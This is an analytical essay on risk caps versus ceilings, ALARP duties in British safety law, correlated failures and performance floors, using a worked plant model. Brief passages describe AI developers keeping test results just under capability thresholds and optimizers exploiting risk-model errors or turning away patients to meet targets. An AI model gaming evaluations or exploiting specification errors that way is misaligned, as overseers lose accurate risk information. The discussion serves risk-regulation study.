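| No cap | 991–1,000 | 9,955 | 1% |
| 100 | 901–1,000 | 9,505 | 10% |
| 20 | 501–1,000 | 7,505 | 50% |
| 10 | 1–1,000 | 5,005 | 100% |

The average is ten failures a year in every row. The first step cuts the largest simultaneous failure by 90% and costs each plant an average of 450 units, less than 0.1% of what it spends on guards. Further steps cost more because the optimizer has to use scenarios with cheaper guards. The optimizer reaches the cap in every row, so whenever any plants fail, the maximum permitted number fail together.

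The regulator has to cap the number of plants that can fail together, not only the probability of exceeding a given number. If a rule allowed more than 100 plants to fail together with a probability of at most 0.1%, the optimizer would leave every plant unguarded against scenario 1,000. The rule would permit the largest and most harmful accident in the system, just as the original bound permits the worst accidents at a single plant.

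Such a cap also requires someone to know which scenarios each owner leaves unguarded, and an ordinary certificate doesn't list them. It also divides the cost unevenly. With a cap of 100, owners who receive scenarios 901 to 910 save 900 units less than those who receive 991 to 1,000, so the first group may demand compensation.

### Diversity and gradual release

The cap works in this example because the regulator assigns different weaknesses on purpose. Using different suppliers alone is less reliable. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), 12 language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30%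 of that gain. Mixing models helped much more than mixing programming languages or prompts.

Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than leaving diversity to chance. Even this can't protect against a scenario that nobody has listed. If all the owners use a world model that omits earthquakes, every plant will be equally exposed to an earthquake, even if the owners' lists of guards differ.

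Diversity can also raise the average number of failures if the alternatives are worse. Suppose half the fleet switches from a policy with a 1% risk to one with a 2% risk and entirely different weaknesses. No single scenario can then disable more than 500 copies, but the average rises from ten failures a year to fifteen.

Developers can also release a new policy in stages and stop if the first copies fail. This works well for faults that occur independently at each site. If a fault gives each copy a 10% chance of failing during the trial, testing 50 copies will reveal it 99.5% of the time, before the other 950 are released.

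A trial works badly for rare events that affect every copy at once. If a flood that disables every copy has a 1% chance of happening each year, a one-month trial has less than a 0.1% chance of including it. Adding more copies to the trial doesn't help, because the same flood would hit all of them. A longer trial would help, but it might take decades.

### When correlation does no harm

If small, separate harms just add up, and people can repair or compensate for them equally well at any time, it doesn't matter whether they happen together. A thousand spoiled deliveries cost a company the same in one week as over a century, provided it can afford the bad week. Simultaneous failures are worse when they overwhelm hospitals, exhaust reserves or leave no working copy to take over.

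Correlated failures are better than independent ones when the first failure does nearly all the damage. Suppose 1,000 laboratories store the same virus, each has a 1% chance of letting it escape in a given year, and one escape would start a pandemic. If the failures are independent, at least one escape that year is almost certain, but if the laboratories can fail only in the same rare event, the chance is 1%.

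Shared decisions can also benefit the people they affect. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 30 firms, each with one vacancy, used language models to rank 60 applicants. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found jobs got ones they preferred more, on average. The same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. The number of people hired did not change.

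The firms did best when each used a recent, accurate model, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random. But in a simpler simulation, 20 firms used randomly chosen models and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. Because the firms' rankings were correlated, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent.

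## Should a safety threshold be a ceiling or an allowance?

A safety threshold is an allowance if an operator may take any risk below it. It is a ceiling if the operator must stay below it and keep reducing risk as long as the reduction is worth its cost. British safety law treats thresholds as ceilings.

### A duty that continues below the limit

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three regions. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) rules out the highest risks whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. The lowest risks are broadly acceptable and resemble those that people regard as trivial in daily life. People tolerate the risks in between for their benefits, and expect the operator to keep them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

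Under the framework HSE still relies on, a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for workers, and the limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both groups.

The duty to reduce risk applies in all three regions. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's October 2025 guide for its inspectors, states that an operator has this duty however small the risk is. An operator can therefore break the law even if it meets every numerical limit.

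The limits themselves have less legal force. Under a 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the numerical framework has no legal status and serves mainly to direct inspectors' attention. An existing plant may run above the upper limit for a time if its owner has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a plan to do so later. British law requires owners to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, whereas a probabilistic safety bound requires only that risk stay within the threshold.

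### Two kinds of exposure limit

In 2001, HSE set two kinds of limit for harmful substances in workplace air. If a substance seemed harmless below a certain dose, HSE could set a standard at a level where it expected minimal risk. If it could find no safe dose and the health effects were serious, it set a maximum limit. Employers had to stay below the maximum and then reduce exposure as far as was reasonably practicable.

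A limit on the probability of an accident is more like a ceiling than an allowance, because risk below the limit is still harmful. A plant that goes from a 0.5% risk to a 1% risk has twice as many accidents on average.

### Limits that tighten with the death toll

HSE regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. By official estimates from the 2000s, about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded this frequency.

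ONR's draft is stricter about larger accidents. For accidents at a nuclear site that cause 100 or more deaths from radiation, the upper limit is 1 in 100,000 a year. The draft also limits how often accidents may happen based on the radiation dose they could give someone outside the site. Those with a dose of 0.1 to 1 millisievert may happen up to once a year. Each tenfold increase in dose cuts the permitted frequency to a tenth, down to 1 in 10,000 a year for doses above 1,000 millisieverts.

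An optimizer that faced only these limits would tend to choose the worst accidents in each tier, as in the plant with three tiers. The top tier has no maximum, so an accident that kills 100,000 people counts the same as one that kills 100. The draft partly covers this gap by separately requiring operators to show that accidents leading to large or early releases of radioactivity are physically impossible or extremely unlikely.

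Limits can also depend on what it costs to meet them. In 2001, HSE advised against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than the general limit for the public. HSE reasoned that refusing permission for new homes costs little compared with making changes where people already live.

### What counts as reasonably practicable

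The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if they can show a "gross disproportion" between the two.

The burden of proof is therefore on the owner. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* emphasises that, unlike in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, an owner may have to adopt a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. In its two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

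Neither the courts nor HSE has fixed how large the disproportion must be. HSE does list rules of thumb, which go back to its evidence at the 1980s public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station. Costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For the public, the factor is two for low risks and ten for high ones.

Suppose a measure would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of one death. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the measure's benefit is worth about £1,000 a year. With a factor of three, the owner must install it if it costs up to £3,000 a year, and with a factor of ten, up to £10,000.

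Inspectors rarely need this calculation, because they can usually compare a site's precautions with established good practice. It matters more for new technologies, where no such practice exists.

### A weight on harm under a ceiling

An optimizer can follow a similar rule if its objective includes harm:

minimise cost + *w* · E[harm], subject to P(harm) ≤ ε.

The weight *w* is the value of preventing one unit of harm, multiplied by the disproportion factor. If society would pay £2,000 to prevent an injury and the factor is ten, *w* is £20,000 per injury.

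In the thousand-scenario plant, leaving scenario *i* unguarded saves *i* units and adds *i*²/1,000,000 units of expected harm. The net saving is

*i* − *w* · *i*²/1,000,000.

The net saving from leaving a mild scenario unguarded is small because its guard is cheap. For severe scenarios, the harm outweighs the saving if *w* is large enough. The net saving is highest at *i* = 500,000/*w*, which is scenario 250 when *w* is 2,000. The optimizer still drops ten guards, but they are now the ones for the scenarios around number 250.

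| Weight *w* | Unguarded scenarios | Chance of harm | Expected yearly harm | Shadow price per 0.1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 991–1,000 | 1% | 9.91 | 990 |
| 400 | 991–1,000 | 1% | 9.91 | 598 |
| 2,000 | 245–254 | 1% | 0.62 | 125 |
| 20,000 | 20–29 | 1% | 0.006 | 12 |
| 220,000 | 1–4 | 0.4% | 0.00003 | 0 |

A weight of 2,000 reduces expected harm by 94% compared with the bound alone, and the owners spend 7,460 units more on guards. But a weight below about 500 doesn't change the plan, because leaving the worst ten scenarios unguarded still brings the largest net saving. With a weight of 220,000, only the four mildest scenarios are worth leaving unguarded, and the plant stays well below the ceiling.

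The weight would not be enough without the ceiling. At *w* = 2,000, leaving any of the 499 mildest scenarios unguarded brings a net saving, so without a ceiling the optimizer would leave them all unguarded. The plant would have an accident about once every two years, and expected harm would be 41.5 units, four times as much as under the original 1% bound. HSE likewise objects that relying on costs and benefits alone puts no upper limit on risk.

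With any of the first four weights, the plant's modelled risk is still exactly 1%, so if the model underestimates the chance of the ten unguarded scenarios, the true risk exceeds the 1% ceiling. The weight makes the resulting accidents milder, but it creates a margin for error only when it is high enough to bring the modelled risk below the ceiling.

### One guard at a time

The formula describes owners who pay *w* for every unit of harm, for instance in damages. A legal duty to install every guard that is worth its cost has a weaker effect if inspectors examine each guard separately.

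At *w* = 2,000, the guard for scenario 499 costs 499 units and prevents harm worth 498, so the owners may leave it out. They must install the guard for scenario 500 and every more expensive guard. The owners save the most by leaving scenarios 490 to 499 unguarded. This plan meets both the ceiling and the duty, but its expected harm is 2.4 units, about four times as much as under the formula. If the owners were allowed to leave an eleventh scenario unguarded, they would gain another 489 units, compared with a net gain of 125 if they paid for harm.

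Inspectors could close this gap by asking whether the operator should guard against a different scenario instead. Guarding against scenario 499 instead of scenario 250 would cost 249 units more and prevent harm worth 373. ONR expects operators to consider combinations of measures as well as single ones, and to choose the safest combination that is reasonably practicable.

### Disputes over the weight

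Somebody has to choose *w*, and small changes in legal wording can change it greatly. In the plant, reducing the disproportion factor from ten to one lowers *w* from 20,000 to 2,000 and raises expected harm a hundredfold, even though the ceiling stays at 1%.

Britain is now debating such a change. In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended a law that would replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that a court had already called the existing test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute in *Quantum v Baker*.

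The government responded in March 2026. According to *Building our nuclear nation* (Minhinick, 2026), it accepted the principle of all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations but will not carry out every one as proposed. In a statement to the UK Parliament, it promised an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability framework for nuclear projects.

The taskforce blamed the current system for making Britain one of the most expensive places to build nuclear plants. One argument for a lower weight is that the ALARP calculation leaves out harm elsewhere. In HSE's example, a railway raises its fares and some passengers may switch to cars, which are more dangerous. The railway doesn't have to count that risk. A high weight could likewise delay a nuclear plant that would have replaced a more harmful source of power. But this argument supports counting those other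 harms, and doesn't show that the people near the plant should count for less.

The weight also depends on a common scale for different harms, which causes the same difficulties as it does for a cap on expected harm.

### Who decides that enough has been done?

The operator first judges which safety measures are reasonably practicable, and it saves money if it decides that no further measures are. HSE therefore doesn't accept a cost–benefit analysis as the only argument against a measure. It also expects operators to check how their conclusions change under different assumptions. Operators may count only a measure's unavoidable costs, and whether they can afford it is irrelevant.

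They may, however, count lost profit. ONR counts the income a power station loses while it is shut down to install a safety measure. The same safety work is therefore easier to reject when electricity prices are high, even though the danger to people is the same.

Once a risk falls into the broadly acceptable region, ONR will not usually seek further improvements, even though the law still requires them if they are reasonably practicable. An operator that cares only about inspections can therefore treat the boundary of that region as its allowance. In its October 2025 guide, ONR says new plants should aim for this boundary where reasonably practicable. In the 2026 draft, ONR renames it the "regulatory focus level" and warns inspectors not to treat it as a target. The final version is expected in December 2026 (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*,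 2026).

An operator might also stay within a yearly limit by averaging a dangerous month with eleven safe ones. The draft allows temporary increases in risk, for example to repair a plant or dismantle an old one, but the operator may not justify them only by averages or by their short duration. Inspectors should be wary if the operator keeps extending the period of higher risk.

Risks in British workplaces are usually far below the upper limits. In 1999/2000, a construction worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident was about 1 in 21,000, compared with the limit of 1 in 1,000. The public's yearly risk of death from gas accidents was about 1 in 1.5 million. These figures are only weak evidence that the ALARP duty works, because the limits were meant for the activities that are hardest to control, according to HSE. Most industries might have met them easily without the duty. Industry-wide averages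 also hide the higher risks of the most dangerous jobs.

### When better safety technology raises the risk

Organisations may respond to better safety technology by taking more risk, an effect called *risk compensation*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

A simple model shows how this could happen at an AI company. The company chooses how capable to make its system, *C*, while outside researchers determine the level of safety technology, *S*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), so doubling *S* lets the company double *C* at the same risk. A catastrophe is worth zero to the company, and any other outcome is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the system. The company maximises

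(*C* + *k*) · e^(−*C*/*S*).

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k* if *S* is above *k*, and zero otherwise. If safety technology is poor, the company builds nothing and the risk is zero. As *S* improves, the company raises *C* so quickly that the risk grows too.

The table uses *k* = 10 and adds two possible rules. One limits the risk to 1%. The other makes the company count an extra loss of 20 units if a catastrophe happens, to represent harm to other people. This has the same effect as raising *k* to 30.

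| Safety technology *S* | Risk with no rule | Risk with a 1% limit | Risk when harm to others counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| 20 | 39% | 1% | 0% |
| 40 | 53% | 1% | 22% |

Under the limit, the company uses every later improvement in safety to build a more capable system, and the risk stays at 1%. Counting harm to others keeps the risk at zero for longer, but the company starts to compensate once *S* exceeds 30. With both rules, the risk is zero at *S* = 20 and 1% at *S* = 40.

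These results depend on the assumption that more capability is always worth more. If capability beyond *C* = 10 were useless, the risk with no rule would peak at 39% and then fall to about 10% at *S* = 100 and 1% at *S* = 1,000. Aviation probably followed a similar path. Few people died in the earliest aircraft because hardly anyone flew in them. Large numbers of deaths became possible only when aircraft were safe enough to attract passengers, and later improvements made each flight much safer. The model also leaves out competition, because it has only one company, and assumes that the company knows the true risk.

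### Thresholds for AI developers

An AI developer's safety framework creates an allowance if it permits the release of any model whose estimated risk is below a threshold. The developer can then use better safeguards to release more capable models at the same risk. To make the threshold a ceiling, the framework would also have to make the developer answer the two questions that ONR puts at the centre of an ALARP case: what more could the developer do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do that?

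A threshold can also be set on a model's capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, with stricter safeguards required above it. A developer that wants to avoid the cost of those safeguards then has a reason to keep its models' test results just below the threshold. Requiring developers to reduce risk whether a model is above or below the threshold would weaken that incentive.

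The British duty covers risks from work activities in general, so it applies to an employer that lets an AI system run a chemical plant. HSE warns that AI could create or increase risks if employers don't control them, but the regulator is still developing its approach to AI.

Applying ALARP to advanced AI would be harder than applying it to a chemical plant. Inspectors would have less established good practice to use as a baseline, so more would depend on estimates of cost and harm, which the developer would usually make. Delaying or restricting a very profitable model could also cost billions in lost revenue. If that revenue counts as part of the sacrifice, a developer could argue that preventing even expensive harms doesn't justify the delay. The more a system earns, the less the duty to reduce risk would restrain its developer, and the more safety would depend on the ceiling.

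## What if risk is minimised subject to a performance floor?

A chance constraint fixes the permitted risk and maximises performance. The reverse approach fixes the performance that a system has to deliver and makes harm as unlikely as possible:

minimise P(harm), subject to performance ≥ *f*.

The level *f* is a *performance floor*. An optimizer that minimises risk subject to this floor gives up any performance above *f* that it can trade for safety, just as an optimizer under a cap on risk trades unused risk for more performance.

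### Roy's rule and Telser's rule

The idea began in finance. In 1952 A. D. Roy proposed that investors choose the portfolio with the lowest probability of disaster, meaning a return at or below some level *d*. In 1955 L. G. Telser proposed maximising the expected return while keeping the probability of disaster at or below α, which is a chance constraint. Ding and Lu, in *How's the Performance of the Optimized Portfolios by Safety-First Rules*, compare the two. If returns follow a normal distribution, Roy's investor maximises

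(μ − *d*) / σ,

where μ is the expected return and σ is its standard deviation. This ratio is the number of standard deviations between the expected return and disaster.

Ding and Lu illustrate the rules with a market where a "disaster" is any return of 0.21% or less. If returns are normally distributed, their formulas give Roy's portfolio an expected return of 3.0% and a 40.5% chance of disaster. Telser's rule, with the chance of disaster capped at α = 41%, gives an expected return of 4.8% and uses the whole allowance. Roy's portfolio gives up more than a third of that return to reduce the chance of disaster by half a percentage point.

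An investor who needs more than 3.0% can add a floor on expected return to Roy's rule. If the floor is set at Telser's 4.8%, the safest portfolio that meets it is Telser's.

### One frontier, two ways to pick a point

When a risk cap is binding, a policy that maximises performance under the cap also minimises risk subject to a suitable performance floor. Let V(ε) be the best performance under a risk cap ε, and suppose that any lower cap would reduce it. Set the floor at V(ε). The best capped policy meets this floor, so the lowest attainable risk is at most ε. It can't be less than ε, because a policy that met the floor at a lower risk would also satisfy a lower cap without any loss of performance. The lowest attainable risk is therefore ε, and the capped policy attains it.

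If the cap doesn't bind, several policies may tie for the best performance, and minimising risk subject to the floor selects the safest of them. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, adds this to the capped problem as a separate rule, so that among portfolios with the same expected wealth, the investor takes the one with the lowest probability of ruin.

Arzac also criticises fixed caps because under them no gain in expected wealth can justify even a tiny increase in the probability of ruin beyond the limit, which contradicts the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. A fixed floor is just as rigid, since it rejects a plan that falls one pound short even if that plan would halve the risk. Arzac advises working out the best portfolio for every possible cap before choosing a cap. Once the whole frontier is known, it makes no difference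 whether the choice is written as a cap or a floor, until costs change.

### The plant with a spending limit

In the thousand-scenario plant, a performance floor is a limit on spending. Full protection costs 500,500 units. If the owners may spend at most 495,000, they have to save 5,500. Dropping the five most expensive guards saves only 4,990, so they must leave at least six scenarios unguarded, and the lowest possible risk is 0.6%.

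Dropping any one of many sets of six guards saves enough. If the optimizer breaks the tie by cost, it leaves scenarios 995 to 1,000, the six worst, unguarded. If it randomised, it would always drop the guards for 996 to 1,000 and drop the guard for 995 about half the time, for an average spending of exactly 495,000 and a risk of 0.55%.

Compared with the plan under the 1% bound, accidents happen 40% less often and the owners spend 3,970 units more, but each accident still does at least 990 units of harm. The optimizer still ranks guards by their cost per unit of probability, so reversing the objective and the constraint reduces the amount of risk without changing its kind.

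To change the kind, the owners have to change what they minimise. The table shows three plans that stay within the spending limit.

| What the optimizer minimises | Unguarded scenarios | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, then cost | 995–1,000 | 0.6% | 5.97 | 1,000 |
| Chance of harm, then expected harm | 914–918 and 920 | 0.6% | 5.04 | 846 |
| Expected harm | 1–105 except 65 | 10.4% | 0.39 | 11 |

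Minimising expected harm makes accidents 17 times as frequent as in the first plan but cuts expected harm by about 94%. As with a cap on expected harm, this result depends on how the cost of guards rises with severity.

### When costs change

Suppose better technology makes every guard 2% cheaper. Full protection then costs 490,490 units, which is within the spending limit, so the owners guard against everything and the risk falls to zero. Under the 1% bound, they would still leave ten scenarios unguarded and keep the savings.

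If every guard instead costs 2% more, the spending limit forces the owners to leave sixteen scenarios unguarded, and the risk rises from 0.6% to 1.6%. The 1% bound would have kept the risk at 1% and made the owners pay more. A performance floor alone therefore sets no upper limit on risk.

### Safest first, then cheapest

Researchers in automated planning use a stricter version of the idea for tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal but may enter a *dead end*, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the example of an expedition to the top of Mount Everest. The climbers put no finite price on their lives, so the planner first finds the highest attainable probability of success, and then the cheapest plan that attains it. This rule is *lexicographic* because cost matters only when plans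 tie on probability of success, just as the second letters of words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters match.

*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) compares three plans for reaching a goal. Plans A and B both reach it 95% of the time, and their successful trips cost an average of 1.05 and 2.05 units respectively. Plan C reaches the goal only 5% of the time, but its first step earns a reward, so its average cost is −0.9. A planner that minimises average cost picks plan C. The safest-first planner rules out plan C and then prefers A to B.

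Kolobov and colleagues contrast the expedition with a trip to a concert, where failure costs only the price of the ticket. For the concert, the traveller can add a fixed penalty for failure to the other costs and minimise the total. They prove that if the penalty is high enough, minimising this total gives the same plan as putting success first.

Maximising the chance of success is the same as minimising harm only if every failure is a harm. Suppose one route up a mountain gives climbers a 90% chance of reaching the summit and a 10% chance of death, while another gives an 80% chance of the summit, a 19% chance of turning back alive and a 1% chance of death. Climbers who maximise their chance of success would take the first route, which has ten times the risk of death. If they minimised only the risk of death, they would stay at home, so they also need a performance floor, such as a 75% chance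 of reaching the summit.

A floor also limits how much performance an agent may sacrifice for safety. Without one, a lexicographic planner that ranks safety first accepts any loss of performance for any reduction in risk. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) cites earlier work in which such planners often discarded very efficient plans for negligible gains in safety. It proposes that an operator choose a minimum probability of success and that the planner then minimise the cost of successful trips. If the operator chooses the highest attainable probability, this becomes the lexicographic rule.

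In experiments on standard planning problems, varying the operator's threshold produced the full range of trade-offs between success and cost, while the safest-first planner returned only the most cautious plan. A third method limited the probability of failure and added a penalty for each failure to the average cost. Its results depended on the size of the penalty rather than on the threshold. The experiments compare a cap on failure with strict priority for safety, so they don't test a floor set between the extremes.

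Most research on safe reinforcement learning still uses caps. Mestres and colleagues frame the general problem as maximising reward under a limit on cost or on the probability of harm. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises cost while requiring the agent to reach its goal and avoid danger with a set probability.

### Who sets the floor, and how they measure it

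A regulator can choose a risk cap without knowing what safety costs. To choose a performance floor, it has to know how much performance is necessary, and the owners usually know this better than the regulator does. Owners who want to run the 1% plan could tell the regulator that they can't spend more than 490,545 units. The safest plan within that limit leaves scenarios 991 to 1,000 unguarded, just as the plan chosen under the 1% bound did.

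Competition can push the floor up. In the earlier model of an AI company, better safety technology cut the risk from 39% to about 10% when a capability of 10 was enough. But if rivals improve and the company then needs a capability of 50 to stay in business, the same technology leaves the risk at 39%. Floors are easier to defend where the need is fixed, as when a hospital must keep its emergency department open.

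The way performance is measured can also make the chosen plan less safe. In an example by Roche and colleagues, a safe route always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky route reaches it 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails early at a cost of 15, including a penalty. The risky route costs 19 on average because failed trips cost less than successful ones. If the floor requires an average cost of at most 19, it rules out the safe route, and the safest remaining plan fails 60% of the time. Measuring cost only over successful trips avoids this.

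An optimizer may also meet a performance floor by choosing easier work. A hospital scheduling system that must treat 100,000 patients a year while harming as few of them as possible could turn away the sickest. If harm is measured against what would have happened had the system done nothing, the patients it turns away would not count as harmed.

### Searching for errors in the risk estimate

With a performance floor, the optimizer minimises estimated risk, so it favours policies whose risk is underestimated. This is the optimizer's curse applied to risk. In the earlier test of 100 policies, each with a true risk of 1.2%, the lowest estimate would be about 0.93% on average.

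Errors in the world model have a similar effect. Suppose again that the plant's model halves the probabilities of scenarios 501 to 520. Under the 495,000 limit, the cheapest of the plans with the lowest modelled risk leaves scenarios 510 to 520 unguarded. Its modelled risk is 0.55%, but its true risk is 1.1%, almost twice the 0.6% that the owners could have achieved with a correct model.

A cap would have done worse here, because the floor left less total risk for the error to multiply. With the same faulty model, the optimizer under the 1% bound reached a true risk of 2%. But once a policy meets a cap, lowering the risk estimate further doesn't improve the optimizer's score, whereas an optimizer that minimises risk scores better with every additional error that lowers the estimate.

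### A floor and a ceiling together

A regulator can combine the two limits by requiring performance of at least *f* and risk of at most ε. The developer finds the safest policy that meets the performance floor. If that policy's risk is at most ε, the system may run. Otherwise, no policy meets both limits, and the system should not operate.

With a spending limit of 495,000 and a risk ceiling of 1%, the plant runs at a risk of 0.6%. If guards become 2% more expensive, the lowest risk it can achieve within the spending limit is 1.6%, so it has to stop until its owners raise the limit to about 500,400. The ceiling prevents the performance floor from pushing the risk above 1%. Under the floor, the plant spends any money left after meeting the ceiling on reducing risk further, but neither constraint changes which scenarios go unguarded.

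Schmid and colleagues recommend a similar check before solving a capped problem. They compute the safest policy available, and if that policy is not safe enough, the problem has no solution. When no policy meets the risk limit, Brázdil and colleagues' planner instead searches for the policy with the lowest risk and, among equally safe policies, the one with the highest payoff.

When no plan meets the risk limit, whether a system should stop or take the least risky plan depends on what happens if it stops. An idle plant harms nobody, so it can wait. An aircraft already in flight still has to land, so it should take the least risky route. Stopping also costs the owners the most when demand is highest, which is when they will press hardest for a looser limit.

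### Does a floor relieve optimisation pressure?

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve optimisation pressure. A chance constraint is such a specification, since any policy with a risk below ε satisfies it. The pressure that raises the risk to ε comes from the performance objective, which is separate from the specification and may have no upper limit. A performance floor removes that pressure, because performance above *f* adds nothing to the objective, but minimising risk creates a new one. The objective is now bounded, since risk can't fall below zero, but few systems can reach zero while doing useful work, so the optimizer can keep searching. Some of the reductions it finds will come from exploiting errors in the model or turning patients away.

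A developer could relieve the pressure on both the performance floor and the risk ceiling by requiring a plan to meet both limits, without optimizing performance or risk. Roche and colleagues describe an existing planner, AtLeastProb, that stops as soon as it finds a plan with the required probability of success. They object that it gives no guidance on which acceptable plan to use.

In the plant, the acceptable plans differ widely in expected harm. Leaving scenarios 546 to 555 unguarded meets both the 1% ceiling and the spending limit, and its expected harm is 3.0 units. That is half the expected harm of the plan that minimised the chance of harm, although accidents are more frequent. Leaving scenarios 991 to 1,000 unguarded also meets both limits, but its expected harm is 9.9 units. A planner that accepts the first plan that meets both limits could return either, depending on where it starts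 looking.
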